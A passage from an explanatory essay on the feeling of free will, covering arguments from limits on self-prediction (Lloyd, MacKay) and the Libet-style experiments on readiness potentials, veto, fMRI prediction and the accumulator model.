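On this account, the feeling that options are open can also be right or wrong. If the police closed the ring road an hour ago and the driver hasn't heard, the road seems reachable to her but isn't. A chooser would plan very badly if its sense of what it could do never depended on what it could bring about. So even in a deterministic world, the feeling would usually track something real about what the chooser can bring about, though not the undetermined future that Searle and Campbell describe.

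### What choosers cannot know about themselves

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) argues that people feel free because they can't know what they will decide until they have decided it, and he offers a mathematical proof that some ignorance of this kind is unavoidable. For years Lloyd went to lunch with his wife at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

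His proof adapts Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no general method can tell whether any given computer program will ever finish. A decider is anything that answers yes-or-no problems by following rules, and every decider and every problem has a number. If somebody had a method for working out any decider's answer to any problem, we could use it to build a new decider, Contrary. Given problem 7, Contrary would use the method to find decider 7's answer to that problem, then give the opposite answer. It would do the same for every other problem, using the decider with the same number.

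Contrary is also a decider, so it has a number, say 50. When it receives problem 50, it works out what decider 50 answers to that problem and gives the opposite. But decider 50 is Contrary itself, so its answer would have to be the opposite of its own answer. That is impossible, so the method can't exist.

People have limited time, and Lloyd extends the argument to deciders with deadlines. If a decider has not answered by its deadline, we count its silence as a no. We can then always find its answer by running through its own steps, but no general method can always finish within the deadline. If one did, Contrary could use it and answer in time, and the contradiction would return. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself takes more effort than being yourself. His result holds for deterministic machines, machines that make random guesses and quantum computers.

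The mathematics is sound, but it explains less about the feeling than Lloyd suggests. The theorem shows that no method can predict every decider's answer to every problem. Many individual decisions may still be predictable, as Lloyd acknowledges, and the driver's is one of them. Anyone who knows her rule, including the driver herself, can predict "bridge" without simulating her brain. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch from his record, which was also available to him, so his sense that anything was possible can't have come from a mathematical barrier to knowing what he would order. He had either not consulted the record or set it aside while he read the menu, which is much closer to Deery's explanation than to Lloyd's.

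### Forecasts that the driver can defy

Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, made a different argument about self-prediction, which he later called "logical indeterminacy". *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* presents a popular version, in which someone is about to choose between porridge and prunes. An observer who knew the exact state of her brain, and everything that could affect it, might work out which she would choose. But if he showed her the prediction, reading it would change her brain, and his calculation would no longer apply. If he tried to allow for this change, he would have to allow for the effect of that allowance too, and so on without end. MacKay credits the basic logical point to the philosopher Karl Popper.

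MacKay uses this to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones. If you are about to sneeze and someone predicts it, you will sneeze anyway, but if someone predicts that you will have porridge, you can make up your mind again. MacKay thinks the freedom we feel in choosing is our "conscious and demonstrable power" to defy anyone who tries to predict the choice to us. He doesn't think that random events in the brain would add to this freedom. They might bring new ideas to mind, but if they affected how we felt at all, they would make us feel less in control.

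Suppose the driver is contrary, and a screen on her dashboard forecasts her route before she sets off. If it shows "bridge", she takes the ring road, and if it shows "ring road", she takes the bridge. Because she always takes the route that the screen doesn't show, nobody can show her a correct forecast, however much they know and however fast they calculate.

The driver could still be determined down to the last nerve cell. Someone who wrote the forecast down and kept it in his pocket could be right every time, as MacKay accepts. An observer could also predict that the screen will show "bridge" and that the driver will therefore take the ring road. Izolda Takács concludes from the same paradox that determinism contradicts itself and that an all-knowing predictor could not exist even in principle. But the contradiction arises only when we require a prediction to be correct and also to have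 an effect that makes it incorrect. Even if nobody can meet that requirement, causes can still fix the event, and someone who does not interfere can still know what will happen.

The argument does not show that she is free, either. A person with a compulsion to do the opposite of whatever she reads would make the screen's forecast wrong just as reliably, and we would hardly call her choices free. The argument also does not apply to everyone who acts voluntarily. The original driver only wants to get home, so she reads "bridge" and takes the bridge anyway. MacKay's endless series of corrections never starts, because the forecast remains correct after she has read it. The screen could also correctly predict that she will not drive off the bridge into the river, even though staying on the road is as voluntary as anything she does.

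MacKay could reply that the driver still had the power to defy the forecast. But feeling that power means feeling that both routes are still open after reading the forecast, so the reply assumes the feeling he was supposed to explain. Hume's point about proving one's liberty also applies, since a driver who takes the ring road to defy the forecast has acquired a new motive.

A forecast might also give a probability instead of naming a route. *Fixed points and free will* considers whether a driver could always defy these forecasts too. She could, by always taking the bridge when the screen gives it a chance of between 40% and 60%, and tossing a coin when it gives any other figure. No forecast would then match her real chance of taking the bridge. But this rule makes her chance jump suddenly at 40% and 60%. If her chance instead changed smoothly with the figure on the screen, some forecast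 would be right. Her real chance can't be lower than the forecast when the screen shows 0%, or higher when it shows 100%, so the two must be equal at some figure. The essay points out that physics, as we understand it, seems to exclude truly discontinuous effects. If so, the power to defy every possible forecast may be an idealization.

### Is it more than ignorance?

Someone who says "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that one might happen, not that they are able to have one at will. Yudkowsky observes that these two uses of "could" are easy to confuse. A driver who doesn't know whether it will rain on her way home doesn't feel that the rain is up to her. So the feeling that options are open must involve more than not knowing what will happen.

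Explanations that rely on the limits of self-prediction have serious trouble explaining why only a chooser's own future seems to be up to it. Lloyd proves that a chooser can't predict everything it will do, but he uses the same theorem to conclude that it can't predict everything other people will do either, so he needs something else to explain the difference. MacKay does better here because he appeals to a power to affect the outcome as well as a gap in what the chooser knows.

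Causal modelling does not fully solve the problem. The driver can treat the weather as exogenous too. She supposes that it will rain and gets 35 minutes for the bridge, then supposes that it will stay dry and gets 30. In both cases she has changed a variable by hand and ignored its causes, but the rain doesn't feel like an option. Her route differs from the rain because the comparison she is making will determine which route she takes, while nothing she concludes about the rain will affect the weather. Yudkowsky includes this point when he describes the decision procedure as supposing, for each action in turn, that this action is the procedure's own output. Deery and Ismael could add the same point to their account, and it may be the best start towards explaining why the choice seems to be up to her as well as open.

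People also feel free when they know what they will pick. After five hundred evenings, the driver is as sure of taking the bridge as she is of most things, but she still feels she could take the ring road. Yudkowsky has no doubt that he will stay away from the cliff edge, but he can still say that he could jump. The feeling that options are open doesn't seem to fade as a person becomes surer of the choice, though it should if it consisted of not knowing what one will do.

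A defender of the ignorance view can answer that people set this knowledge aside when they deliberate. The driver knows her habits as her husband does, as facts about a certain commuter, but she doesn't use them when she compares the routes. Deery's rich epistemic possibility works this way. The answer is reasonable, but it changes the theory, because the feeling that her options are open now depends on which facts she leaves out of the comparison. She could leave them out even if she knew everything about herself.

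The option-search account can more easily explain why options seem open to people who already know what they will choose, because an option can be reachable however unlikely it is. Yudkowsky says that anyone who is deciding must at some point not yet know what they will decide. But that applies only until they finish comparing the options, and "I would get there if I chose to" remains true afterwards. So the ring road can still seem open to a driver who is already halfway to the bridge.

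The theory has more trouble explaining why options that nobody has searched seem open. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, signing as Scott Aaronson, objected that our minds may never list many of the things we could do. The driver has never considered going home by way of the airport, yet if you ask her, she will say she could. Perhaps your question makes her run the search, and she immediately finds the airport marked as reachable. The same reply would cover habits, since asking a habitual driver whether she could have gone the other way also makes her think about it. The reply may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to check, because a researcher can't ask people how open an option felt without drawing their attention to it.

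### Explaining what people say and explaining what they feel

A complete account of the driver's search might explain why she says "I could take the ring road" and still not explain why it feels like anything to have the option. David Chalmers draws a similar distinction for consciousness in general, between the hard problem and the "meta-problem" of explaining why people think and say that there is a hard problem. Someone could in principle solve the meta-problem without mentioning experience, by tracing everything people say about it back to processes in their brains. Yudkowsky's homework may likewise require explaining only what causes a judgement about choice, and not the experience of choosing.

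McCarthy writes that if a person or machine reports its choices and says it intends to find out which is best, the report, whether spoken or merely thought, constitutes the sensation of free will. Such a report is easy to confuse with a feeling, but we can imagine a chooser that produces the report and feels nothing. McCarthy himself says that chess programs have simple free will but are not conscious of it.

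He also designed an experiment to test whether apes compare the consequences of their actions. An ape moves a lever to push a prize off one side of a shelf or the other, and the prize bounces off six baffles towards either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape trained on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be working out where the prize would go. That would be good evidence that apes compare options, but it would not show whether both sides of the shelf feel open to them.

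Lloyd distinguishes belief from feeling more carefully. In his test for free will, a chooser asks itself four questions: whether it makes decisions, whether it reaches them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others at least in part, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. Lloyd thinks that a computer's operating system comes close to passing, since it allocates memory to itself as well as to other programs and has to run its procedures to determine their decisions. He adds that none of this requires consciousness, so the test concerns what a chooser would conclude about itself.

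Yudkowsky has a reply to the charge that he explains only judgements. He holds that we experience what goes on in our minds as the way the world is, not as a set of representations. If the driver's brain marks two routes as reachable, it seems to her that two routes are open, and she doesn't notice the marking. This explains why openness seems to belong to the situation and not to her thinking about it, so it explains more than what she says. But the reply assumes that the procedure feels like something to the person who carries it out.

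*Dissolving the Question* also proposes a test of success. When someone has really explained a confusion, Yudkowsky writes, no sense of an unanswered question remains. This is a useful warning against stopping too soon. But many people who fully understand the option-search account still feel that it leaves something out, and the test can't show whether they are right or whether that feeling is another product of the way the brain represents itself.

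A more modest reply is that a theory can explain much of what an experience is like without explaining why there is any experience. A theory of the eye can explain why we see no colours in very dim light, and it is no worse a theory for leaving unexplained why seeing feels like anything. Similarly, option search can explain why the bridge and the ring road seem open to a driver while driving across the river bed does not, and why the ring road still seems open when she knows she won't take it. These are facts about how the options feel to people as well as about what people say.

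Philosophers such as Dennett and Carruthers, who think that experiences of agency are judgements, would deny that such a theory leaves anything out. On their view, explaining why the driver judges that both routes are open also explains her experience. That seems more plausible for openness than for feeling in general. Whether the ring road is open, in the sense that determinism rules out, is a fact about the world, and it could easily seem open to her when it is not. It is much harder to make sense of the idea that she only seems to herself to be feeling something. A full explanation of why people say they are free could show that they are wrong about their options, but it would still be strange to tell them they had never felt free.

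## What did Libet and his successors find about the timing of decisions?

Option search explains why choices seem open when a person has something to compare. Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco, studied the decision of when to flick a wrist, which involves almost no comparison. His results bear on the other part of the feeling of free will, that the choice is up to us. People usually suppose that when they move voluntarily, the conscious wish comes first and starts the movement. Libet tried to find out whether the wish does come first.

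Libet started from a finding, published by Kornhuber and Deecke in 1965, that the voltage at the scalp drifts slowly in the negative direction before people make a movement at a moment of their own choosing. This drift, called the readiness potential, can begin a second or more before the movement. That seemed surprisingly early for something as quick as bending a finger, and Libet wondered whether people become aware of wanting to move equally early.

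### The 1983 experiment

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports data from five of the six right-handed college students recruited, because most of the sixth student's brain recordings were too poor to use.

In each trial, the student sat in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen and looked at its centre. A spot of light started at twelve o'clock and moved around the edge like a second hand, but completed the circle in 2.56 seconds. Each "second" on the dial therefore lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms), so the clock could be used to report very small differences in time. The student let the spot go round once and then, when they felt like it, quickly bent the fingers or wrist of their right hand. To discourage planning, the researchers told students to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time". A few seconds later, the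 student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move, which is called the W time.

Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and the researchers measured all other times from that moment. Another electrode, on the top of the head, recorded the brain's voltage. The readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably in a single trial, so a computer lined up 40 recordings by the start of muscle activity and averaged them. Each onset that Libet reported therefore comes from an average of 40 recordings, and nobody knows when the signal began before any one movement.

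Two other kinds of series served as checks. In one, students reported when they became aware of moving. In the other, they kept still and reported when they felt a weak electrical pulse on the back of the hand, delivered at unpredictable times. Because the researchers knew when each pulse occurred, they could measure how far off the students' clock reports were.

On average, students reported wanting to move 204 ms before the muscle became active, and reported moving 86 ms before it did. They also placed the pulse 47 ms before it happened, which has to be a reporting error. If the same error affected their other reports, the true W time was about 150 ms before the movement. This correction supports Libet's argument because it slightly lengthens the gap between the readiness potential and the wish to move, but correcting other errors in such reports may not support it.

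The researchers sorted the series by the shape of the averaged signal and by whether students recalled having planned any of the 40 movements.

| Type of series | Number of series | Readiness potential begins (ms before movement) | W time (ms before movement) | Average gap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students planned some movements | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
| No planning, usual onset | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 |
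| No planning, late onset | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 |

People who cite the experiment usually mean the middle row. The gap in the last row is much smaller, but its size depends on how one decides where a gradual slope begins. The researchers judged this by eye. When they instead used the point after which 90% of the area under the curve lay, that gap grew to 334 ms. In all 37 series, the averaged signal began before the average W time.

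### Libet's argument

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins even a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. Haggard and Libet later described what was at stake. If the conscious intention had come before the readiness potential, it could have started the brain's preparation, and conscious free will would have been tenable. Since it came afterwards, they argued, it must be a consequence of brain activity rather than the cause of it. To get from the wrist movements to a conclusion about free will in general, the argument needs something like these premises:

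1. The readiness potential marks the process by which the brain starts a voluntary movement.
2. In the experiment, this process began before the students were aware of wanting to move.
3. If the process that starts a movement begins before the person is aware of wanting to move, the conscious wish does not start the movement.
4. If a conscious wish does not start a movement, the person does not make it freely.
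5. Everyday voluntary acts start in the same way as these wrist movements.

It would follow that people do not perform everyday acts freely. Libet never went that far, but others have.

The timings are directly relevant only to premise 2. Premise 1 depends on what the readiness potential reflects, which researchers still dispute. The rest of the argument is largely philosophical, and *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience* (Ota, 2020) classifies the replies to it.

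Alfred Mele disputes premise 3, arguing that different things can start different parts of a process. Unconscious activity might lead to a conscious decision, which then sets off the movement. A domino that falls because another one hit it still knocks over the next, and in the same way an intention can be both a consequence of brain activity and a cause. Other critics point to intentions formed earlier. According to *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019), participants form conditional intentions at the start of such an experiment, and these shape what happens later. Libet's students had consciously agreed to bend their wrists whenever they felt the urge, and probably wouldn't have done so without that agreement.

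David Rosenthal rejects premise 4 because he thinks an unconscious act of will can be just as free as a conscious one. Premise 5 is the easiest to doubt. People care most about freedom when they have reasons to weigh, and Libet's students had none. He chose a meaningless movement because nothing outside the student seemed to prompt it, which he thought made it an ideal example of a free act. Libet and his colleagues wrote that their evidence did not exclude conscious control of acts that people deliberate about. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* mentions more recent experiments that seem to find a readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones.

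### Cancelling a movement

Libet also thought conscious control of spontaneous acts was still possible. People become aware of wanting to move 150 to 200 ms before the muscle becomes active, which he thought gave them time to veto the movement. Some of his students had felt an urge to move, let it pass and waited for another.

His method could not easily test this idea, because the computer lined up its recordings by the start of muscle activity and a vetoed movement has none. If unconscious brain activity comes before a decision to move, it may also come before a decision to stop. Libet said there was no evidence of this, but Ota cites a 2013 study by Filevich, Kühn and Haggard that seems to provide some. They found brain activity that preceded people's choices about whether to respond to something they saw or hold back. Even a fully conscious veto would give people only part of the control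 they believe they have, since doing the right thing often means acting, not just resisting an impulse.

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can cancel a movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same research group, describes their experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten players each faced a light on a screen and pressed a floor button with one foot. They won a point for pressing while the light was green and lost one for pressing after the computer turned it red. Electrodes on the calf showed when the leg muscle became active.

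At first, the computer turned the light red at random moments, and players won about two trials in three. The researchers then used the players' brain recordings to train the computer to recognize when a movement was coming. It now turned the light red when it predicted one, and players won only about one trial in three.

Players hardly ever moved when the light turned red more than about 200 ms before muscle activity. When it turned red later, they could not help starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before reaching the button. The researchers call this limit the point of no return. It probably varies from one movement to the next, and they warn that it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether a person has passed it.

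A trial with a red light and no movement is ambiguous, because the player may have cancelled a movement or may never have been about to make one. The researchers checked in two ways. In 40% of the trials in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 ms before the player moved, so the computer could predict movements that early. The researchers also looked for a change in brain rhythms that accompanies preparation for movement and has a different source from the readiness potential. They found it in the ambiguous trials, which suggests that players had cancelled at least some movements without any outward sign.

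The readiness potential can begin more than a second before a movement, and people can still stop themselves for most of that time. Its onset therefore does not commit them to moving, and calling it the moment the brain decides is misleading. One researcher, in a talk abstract for a meeting of the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium, gives this as a reason to stop treating such signals as evidence of unconscious decisions. Schleim (2026), in *Free will beyond confusion*, compares the situation to wanting to pour juice over someone's sweater and not doing it. He thinks unconscious activity would threaten responsibility only if it forced us into acts that we could not consciously object to.

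The duel is weaker evidence for Libet's veto, since the players stopped because a light told them to, not because they had changed their minds. The 200 ms limit is also close to Libet's W time, so if the light turned red just as a player became aware of wanting to move, it would probably come too late to stop the leg from starting. A player's own veto might work a little later, because the player wouldn't have to see and react to a light, but the experiment didn't measure this.

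### Predicting left or right

The readiness potential leads W time by only a few hundred milliseconds, so critics could blame the gap on inaccurate clock reports. Libet's experiment also could not show whether the signal predicted which of two actions a person would choose, because the students always made the same movement. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to address both problems in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity.

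Participants lay in the scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they chose one of two buttons, one under each index finger, and pressed it immediately. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they consciously made the decision. The average press came 21.6 seconds into the trial, which left a long stretch of earlier brain activity to examine. For 88.6% of the presses, participants reported deciding within the second before they moved.

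The researchers trained a computer to recognize patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right presses. It could predict the choice better than chance from activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, 7 seconds before the reported decision. Blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity, so they estimated that the activity began up to 10 seconds before the decision. Activity in a region further back, around the precuneus, also predicted the choice. In both regions, the pattern of activity differed between the two choices, but the overall level did not increase. The researchers could also predict when a person would decide, up to 5 seconds ahead, but mainly from areas involved in preparing movements.

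Predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*. In a third study, people chose between adding and subtracting numbers instead of between two buttons. Soon (2017) reports about 60% accuracy across all three studies in *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*.

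If the computer is right in six trials out of ten over a long run, the earlier brain activity must contain some information about the coming choice. The lead of several seconds is also far too long to be explained by a misread letter. But the accuracy doesn't show that the brain had already decided. If the brain settled the choice early in only one trial out of five, and the computer predicted those trials perfectly and the rest at chance, it would be right in 20% of trials plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60% overall. It could do equally well if the brain never settled the choice early but had a slight bias towards one button each time, so that the person pressed that button in six trials out of ten. Or the brain might always decide early, with the scanner measuring the decision imprecisely.

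In a press release that Medical Xpress (2008) reprinted, the researchers said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person could still reverse a decision the brain had prepared. Their article made a stronger claim, that frontopolar activity might be the first stage at which the brain made "the actual decision". An early leaning towards one option would explain the data just as well.

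Even perfect prediction would not show that the conscious decision made no difference. Seth Lloyd's wife knew what he would order before he opened the menu, but he still had to choose it for the waiter to bring it. We also can't infer from 60% accuracy whether determinism is true, because the remaining uncertainty could come from poor measurement or real chance.

### Single neurons and repeat studies

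Recordings from inside the skull avoid some of the limits of scalp electrodes and scanners. In 2011, Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman published a study of individual neurons in the supplementary motor area and the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area, where the readiness potential seems to arise. Ota reports that activity there preceded the conscious will to move a hand by about 1,000 ms. Some neurons may have begun changing their firing rate up to 9 seconds before, according to Soon. These recordings make it harder to dismiss the early activity as a product of scalp recording, but the researchers still had to rely on people's reports of when they decided.

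Other studies measured the lateralized readiness potential, the difference between the two sides of the brain that appears when someone prepares to move one particular hand. In 1999, Haggard and Eimer reported that in eight people who chose which hand to use, this signal came 400 to 500 ms before the conscious will to move. In 2002, Trevena and Miller found that the conscious intention came first. If they are right, the early part of the readiness potential may be general preparation, and the brain may prepare a specific movement only after the person has decided on it.

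Libet's two best-known papers on the subject had more than 6,800 citations by June 2021, although the original analysis covered only five people. In *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) combined the published and unpublished studies they could find in which people chose when to make a given movement. The overall pattern largely matched Libet's. But only six studies measured the time between the start of brain activity and the reported intention, which is the interval that matters most for free will, and the combined estimate was highly uncertain. The other intervals are less controversial, since nearly everyone expects both brain activity and the intention to come before the movement.

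*What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 study by Dominik and colleagues that tried to repeat Libet's whole experiment. Its average W time was 105 ms later than Libet's, about 100 ms before the movement. If that figure is correct, brain activity may precede the reported intention by longer than Libet thought, but people would also have less time to veto the movement. The order Libet found has held up fairly well, but the exact intervals, though famous, are much less secure.

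### Whether the will works as it feels

If better experiments confirmed that unconscious brain activity always triggers a movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it, some people would conclude that there is no free will. A more modest conclusion is that the will does not work the way it feels. A compatibilist could accept this and still believe in free will, because an act that starts unconsciously can express the person's own desires and reasons.

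Libet himself wrote, in a 1992 passage that Ota quotes, that his finding went against "each individual's own introspective feeling" of starting such acts consciously. Ota thinks this conflict with experience is the real threat. We experience our actions as created within consciousness, Ota argues, so if unconscious activity triggers them, the experience is inaccurate. Ota then argues that everyday actions feel the same in this respect, and concludes that we do not will our actions freely "in the way we experience them".

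This version avoids several of the earlier replies. The students had consciously agreed to take part, but that makes no difference here, because the feeling of starting a movement concerns the last few seconds at most. Mele's chain of causes doesn't help either if we experience the conscious decision as the beginning of the chain. Ota offers a thought experiment to those who say that freedom doesn't depend on how action feels. In it, all our actions and the brain processes behind them stay the same, but we feel coerced, or feel as if we are merely watching our bodies move. Ota thinks it would be absurd to say that we had lost no freedom. That is plausible, but it shows only that some experience of agency matters to freedom, not that the experience has to be right about where an action begins.

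The argument also depends on what Libet's participants felt, and Ota relies heavily on their report that the urge to move appeared "out of nowhere". That sounds more like Dennett's description of witnessing a decision arrive than like consciously creating one. Someone who feels an urge arrive from an unknown source is not mistaken if it came from unconscious brain activity. The participants also said they felt in conscious control of whether to act, which fits Ota's description better. But that feeling may have been accurate, since people can stop a movement after the readiness potential has begun.

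Extending this conclusion to everyday decisions is harder to defend. Ota borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Kane, in which a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked and has to decide whether to stop and help. Ota argues that she would experience her choice as created within consciousness, just as the students did, so her experience would be inaccurate too. But two experiences can feel the same even when only one is accurate, as in Deery's example of the light switch and the paralysing drug. To show that the businesswoman is mistaken, Ota would need evidence that unconscious activity had also triggered her decision before she was aware of making it. Libet's experiment can't provide that evidence, because the students had nothing to deliberate about.

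## What does the readiness potential measure?

Libet assumed that the readiness potential marks the process by which the brain starts a movement. Kornhuber and Deecke, who discovered the signal, also thought it showed the brain planning, preparing and initiating a voluntary act, and hardly anyone disagreed for more than forty years. This interpretation seemed natural because the signal reliably comes before voluntary movements.

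*What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two views of when the brain decides to move. A "decision" here is a brain event that leads to the movement, whether or not the person is aware of it. On the early-decision view, the brain decides when the voltage first leaves its baseline, often half a second or more before the movement. On the late-decision view, it decides just before the movement, when activity crosses a threshold, and the earlier slope in the voltage comes before any decision.

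These views are hard to test on single movements because the signal is only about a tenth as strong as the surrounding noise. The average of many recordings might be a cleaned-up version of something that happens every time, or it might have a shape that no single recording has. In some studies, the curve also flattens gradually as it is traced back in time, with no obvious starting point.

### The stochastic accumulator

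Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed a late-decision account. They borrowed a model from research on perception, in which someone judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Libet's participants had no evidence about when to move, but the researchers suggested that the brain uses the same mechanism. On this account, agreeing to move fairly soon brings brain activity closer to the threshold, and the timing of the movement then depends on when a random fluctuation in that activity carries it across.

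The model follows a level of activity, x, which changes in each small step of time by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

| Symbol | Meaning | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| x | Current level of activity | starts at 0 |
| I | Steady push towards moving, later called the "imperative" | 0.11 |
| k | Leak, the rate at which activity drains away in proportion to its level | 0.5 |
| ξ | Random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on zero | varies |
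| c | Strength of the noise | 0.1 |
| Δt | Length of a step, in seconds | 0.001 |
| β | Threshold that triggers the movement | 0.298 |

In the first step, the push adds 0.00011, while the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.003, nearly thirty times as much. But the noise largely cancels out over many steps, while the push always acts in the same direction. (The equation has a square root because the spread of many independent random steps grows with the square root of time.) As x rises, more of it leaks away, until the leak balances the push at I/k = 0.22. That is below the threshold of 0.298, so the push alone never triggers a movement. But around that level the noise typically moves x up or down by about 0.1, which is enough to carry it over the threshold.

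The researchers chose the push, leak and threshold to match how long their participants waited before pressing a button. They then ran the model with the same values, averaged the runs and compared the result with the participants' readiness potential. The model's average accounted for 96% of the variation in the participants' averaged voltage between 3 seconds and 150 ms before the press. The researchers attributed the last 150 ms to the brain carrying out a movement it had already decided on.

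### Averaging backwards

An example with invented numbers shows how noise can produce a smooth ramp. Suppose a movement happens when activity reaches 10, and we record the activity level at that moment and at each of the five steps before it.

| Run | 5 steps before | 4 before | 3 before | 2 before | 1 before | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
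| C | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10 |

The average climbs steadily, and faster towards the end, although activity falls at least once in every run.

We chose numbers that make this example neat, but the upward curve comes from lining up the runs at the point where they reached 10. Every run therefore ends at 10. Activity changes gradually, so it was probably still high one step earlier. Further back, the runs have less and less in common, and their average settles near the usual level.

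Suppose a sixth run begins exactly like A, with 2, 5, 8 and 6, but then drops to 3. No movement follows this rise, so its values don't enter the average. If the run crosses the threshold much later, we line it up with the later crossing and never see the earlier rise. We couldn't have told from A's first four values that a movement was coming, so it would be a mistake to date the decision to the point where the average begins to climb.

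### Interruptions and missing movements

Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting thirteen participants as they repeated Libet's task. A click could sound at any moment, and participants had to press the button as soon as they heard it. If activity is always rising and falling, some clicks will come when it is near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. The voltage in the half-second before the click was indeed more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third.

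The participants couldn't have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict, but some might have been about to press anyway. The researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when that happened, and excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial, so readiness that grew with waiting can't explain them. The experiment is good evidence that slow changes in voltage affect how quickly people move. The researchers acknowledged that it did not prove that the readiness potential consists of such changes.

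If noise produces the readiness potential, similar events might also occur when nobody moves. Travers, Khalighinejad, Schurger and Haggard looked for them in *Do readiness potentials happen all the time?* (2020), searching individual recordings for anything that resembled the averaged readiness potential. They found many lookalikes, equally often whether or not participants were allowed to act. But none matched the readiness potential in both its shape over time and its distribution across the scalp, and the same search also found lookalikes in artificial noise. The team concluded that these were false alarms and that the readiness potential may be a specific precursor of voluntary action. According to Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns*, the paper casts doubt on Schurger's own theory.

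The result removes one easy argument for the accumulator model, that readiness potentials can be found everywhere. It does less damage to the model itself, because none of the five runs in the table looks much like their average. If the model is right, searching for copies of the average is a poor way to find the fluctuations behind it.

*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain recordings became more alike before the self-initiated skips, which suggests a consistent preparatory process. But runs of an accumulator model that end at a common threshold also become more alike as they approach it, as the table shows, so this finding doesn't rule out an accumulator.

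In a more direct comparison, *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed 15 people pictures of landscapes. In some trials participants pressed a key to move on, and in others the picture changed by itself after a similar time. A computer trained on the brain recordings could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart only from about 100 ms before the change. This supports a late decision, but the paper's reviewers noted that a small study can easily miss a weak early signal, and that the computer seemed to do slightly better than chance even earlier than that. In the Berlin duel between players and a computer, many correct predictions came more than 200 ms ahead, so 100 ms is probably not a firm limit.

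### Choices that matter

In Libet's experiment, the timing of the students' movements had no consequences. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) asked whether the readiness potential also comes before choices that people care about. Eighteen participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In deliberate trials, they chose which charity should receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, each charity received $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

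Participants took an average of 2.33 seconds over deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds over arbitrary ones. Deliberate choices took longer when participants had rated the two charities similarly beforehand, but arbitrary choices did not. Deliberate choices also agreed with those ratings more often, scoring 0.91 on a measure of consistency where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.52 for arbitrary choices.

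A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices, but the average signal before the deliberate ones did not differ significantly from zero. The first analysis left open whether there was a weak signal before deliberate choices, but a second, which measured voltage against a baseline closer to the movement, gave moderate evidence that there was none. Individual results were less consistent, with the voltage sloping significantly downwards before arbitrary choices in 14 participants and before deliberate choices in 5.

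The accumulator model predicts this difference, because noise should matter most when there are no reasons to favour either option. But someone who thinks the readiness potential marks an unconscious decision could also expect it, since, as Maoz and colleagues point out, the potential should then be weak or absent when people decide consciously. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which view is right, but it greatly weakens the inference from wrist movements to everyday decisions. Pressing a key for a favourite charity is also a voluntary movement, and most participants made it without a detectable readiness potential.

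### From an equation to neurons

The accumulator model is a single equation, and it doesn't explain how neurons, whose pulses last about a thousandth of a second, could produce a ramp that lasts a thousand times as long. Jake Gavenas and colleagues studied this in 2024 with a computer simulation of neurons that exchange pulses and form competing clusters. Without any outside signal, one cluster would gradually start to dominate, and slow-acting connections kept its activity from dying away. The resulting ramps began about 2 seconds before activity reached the threshold.

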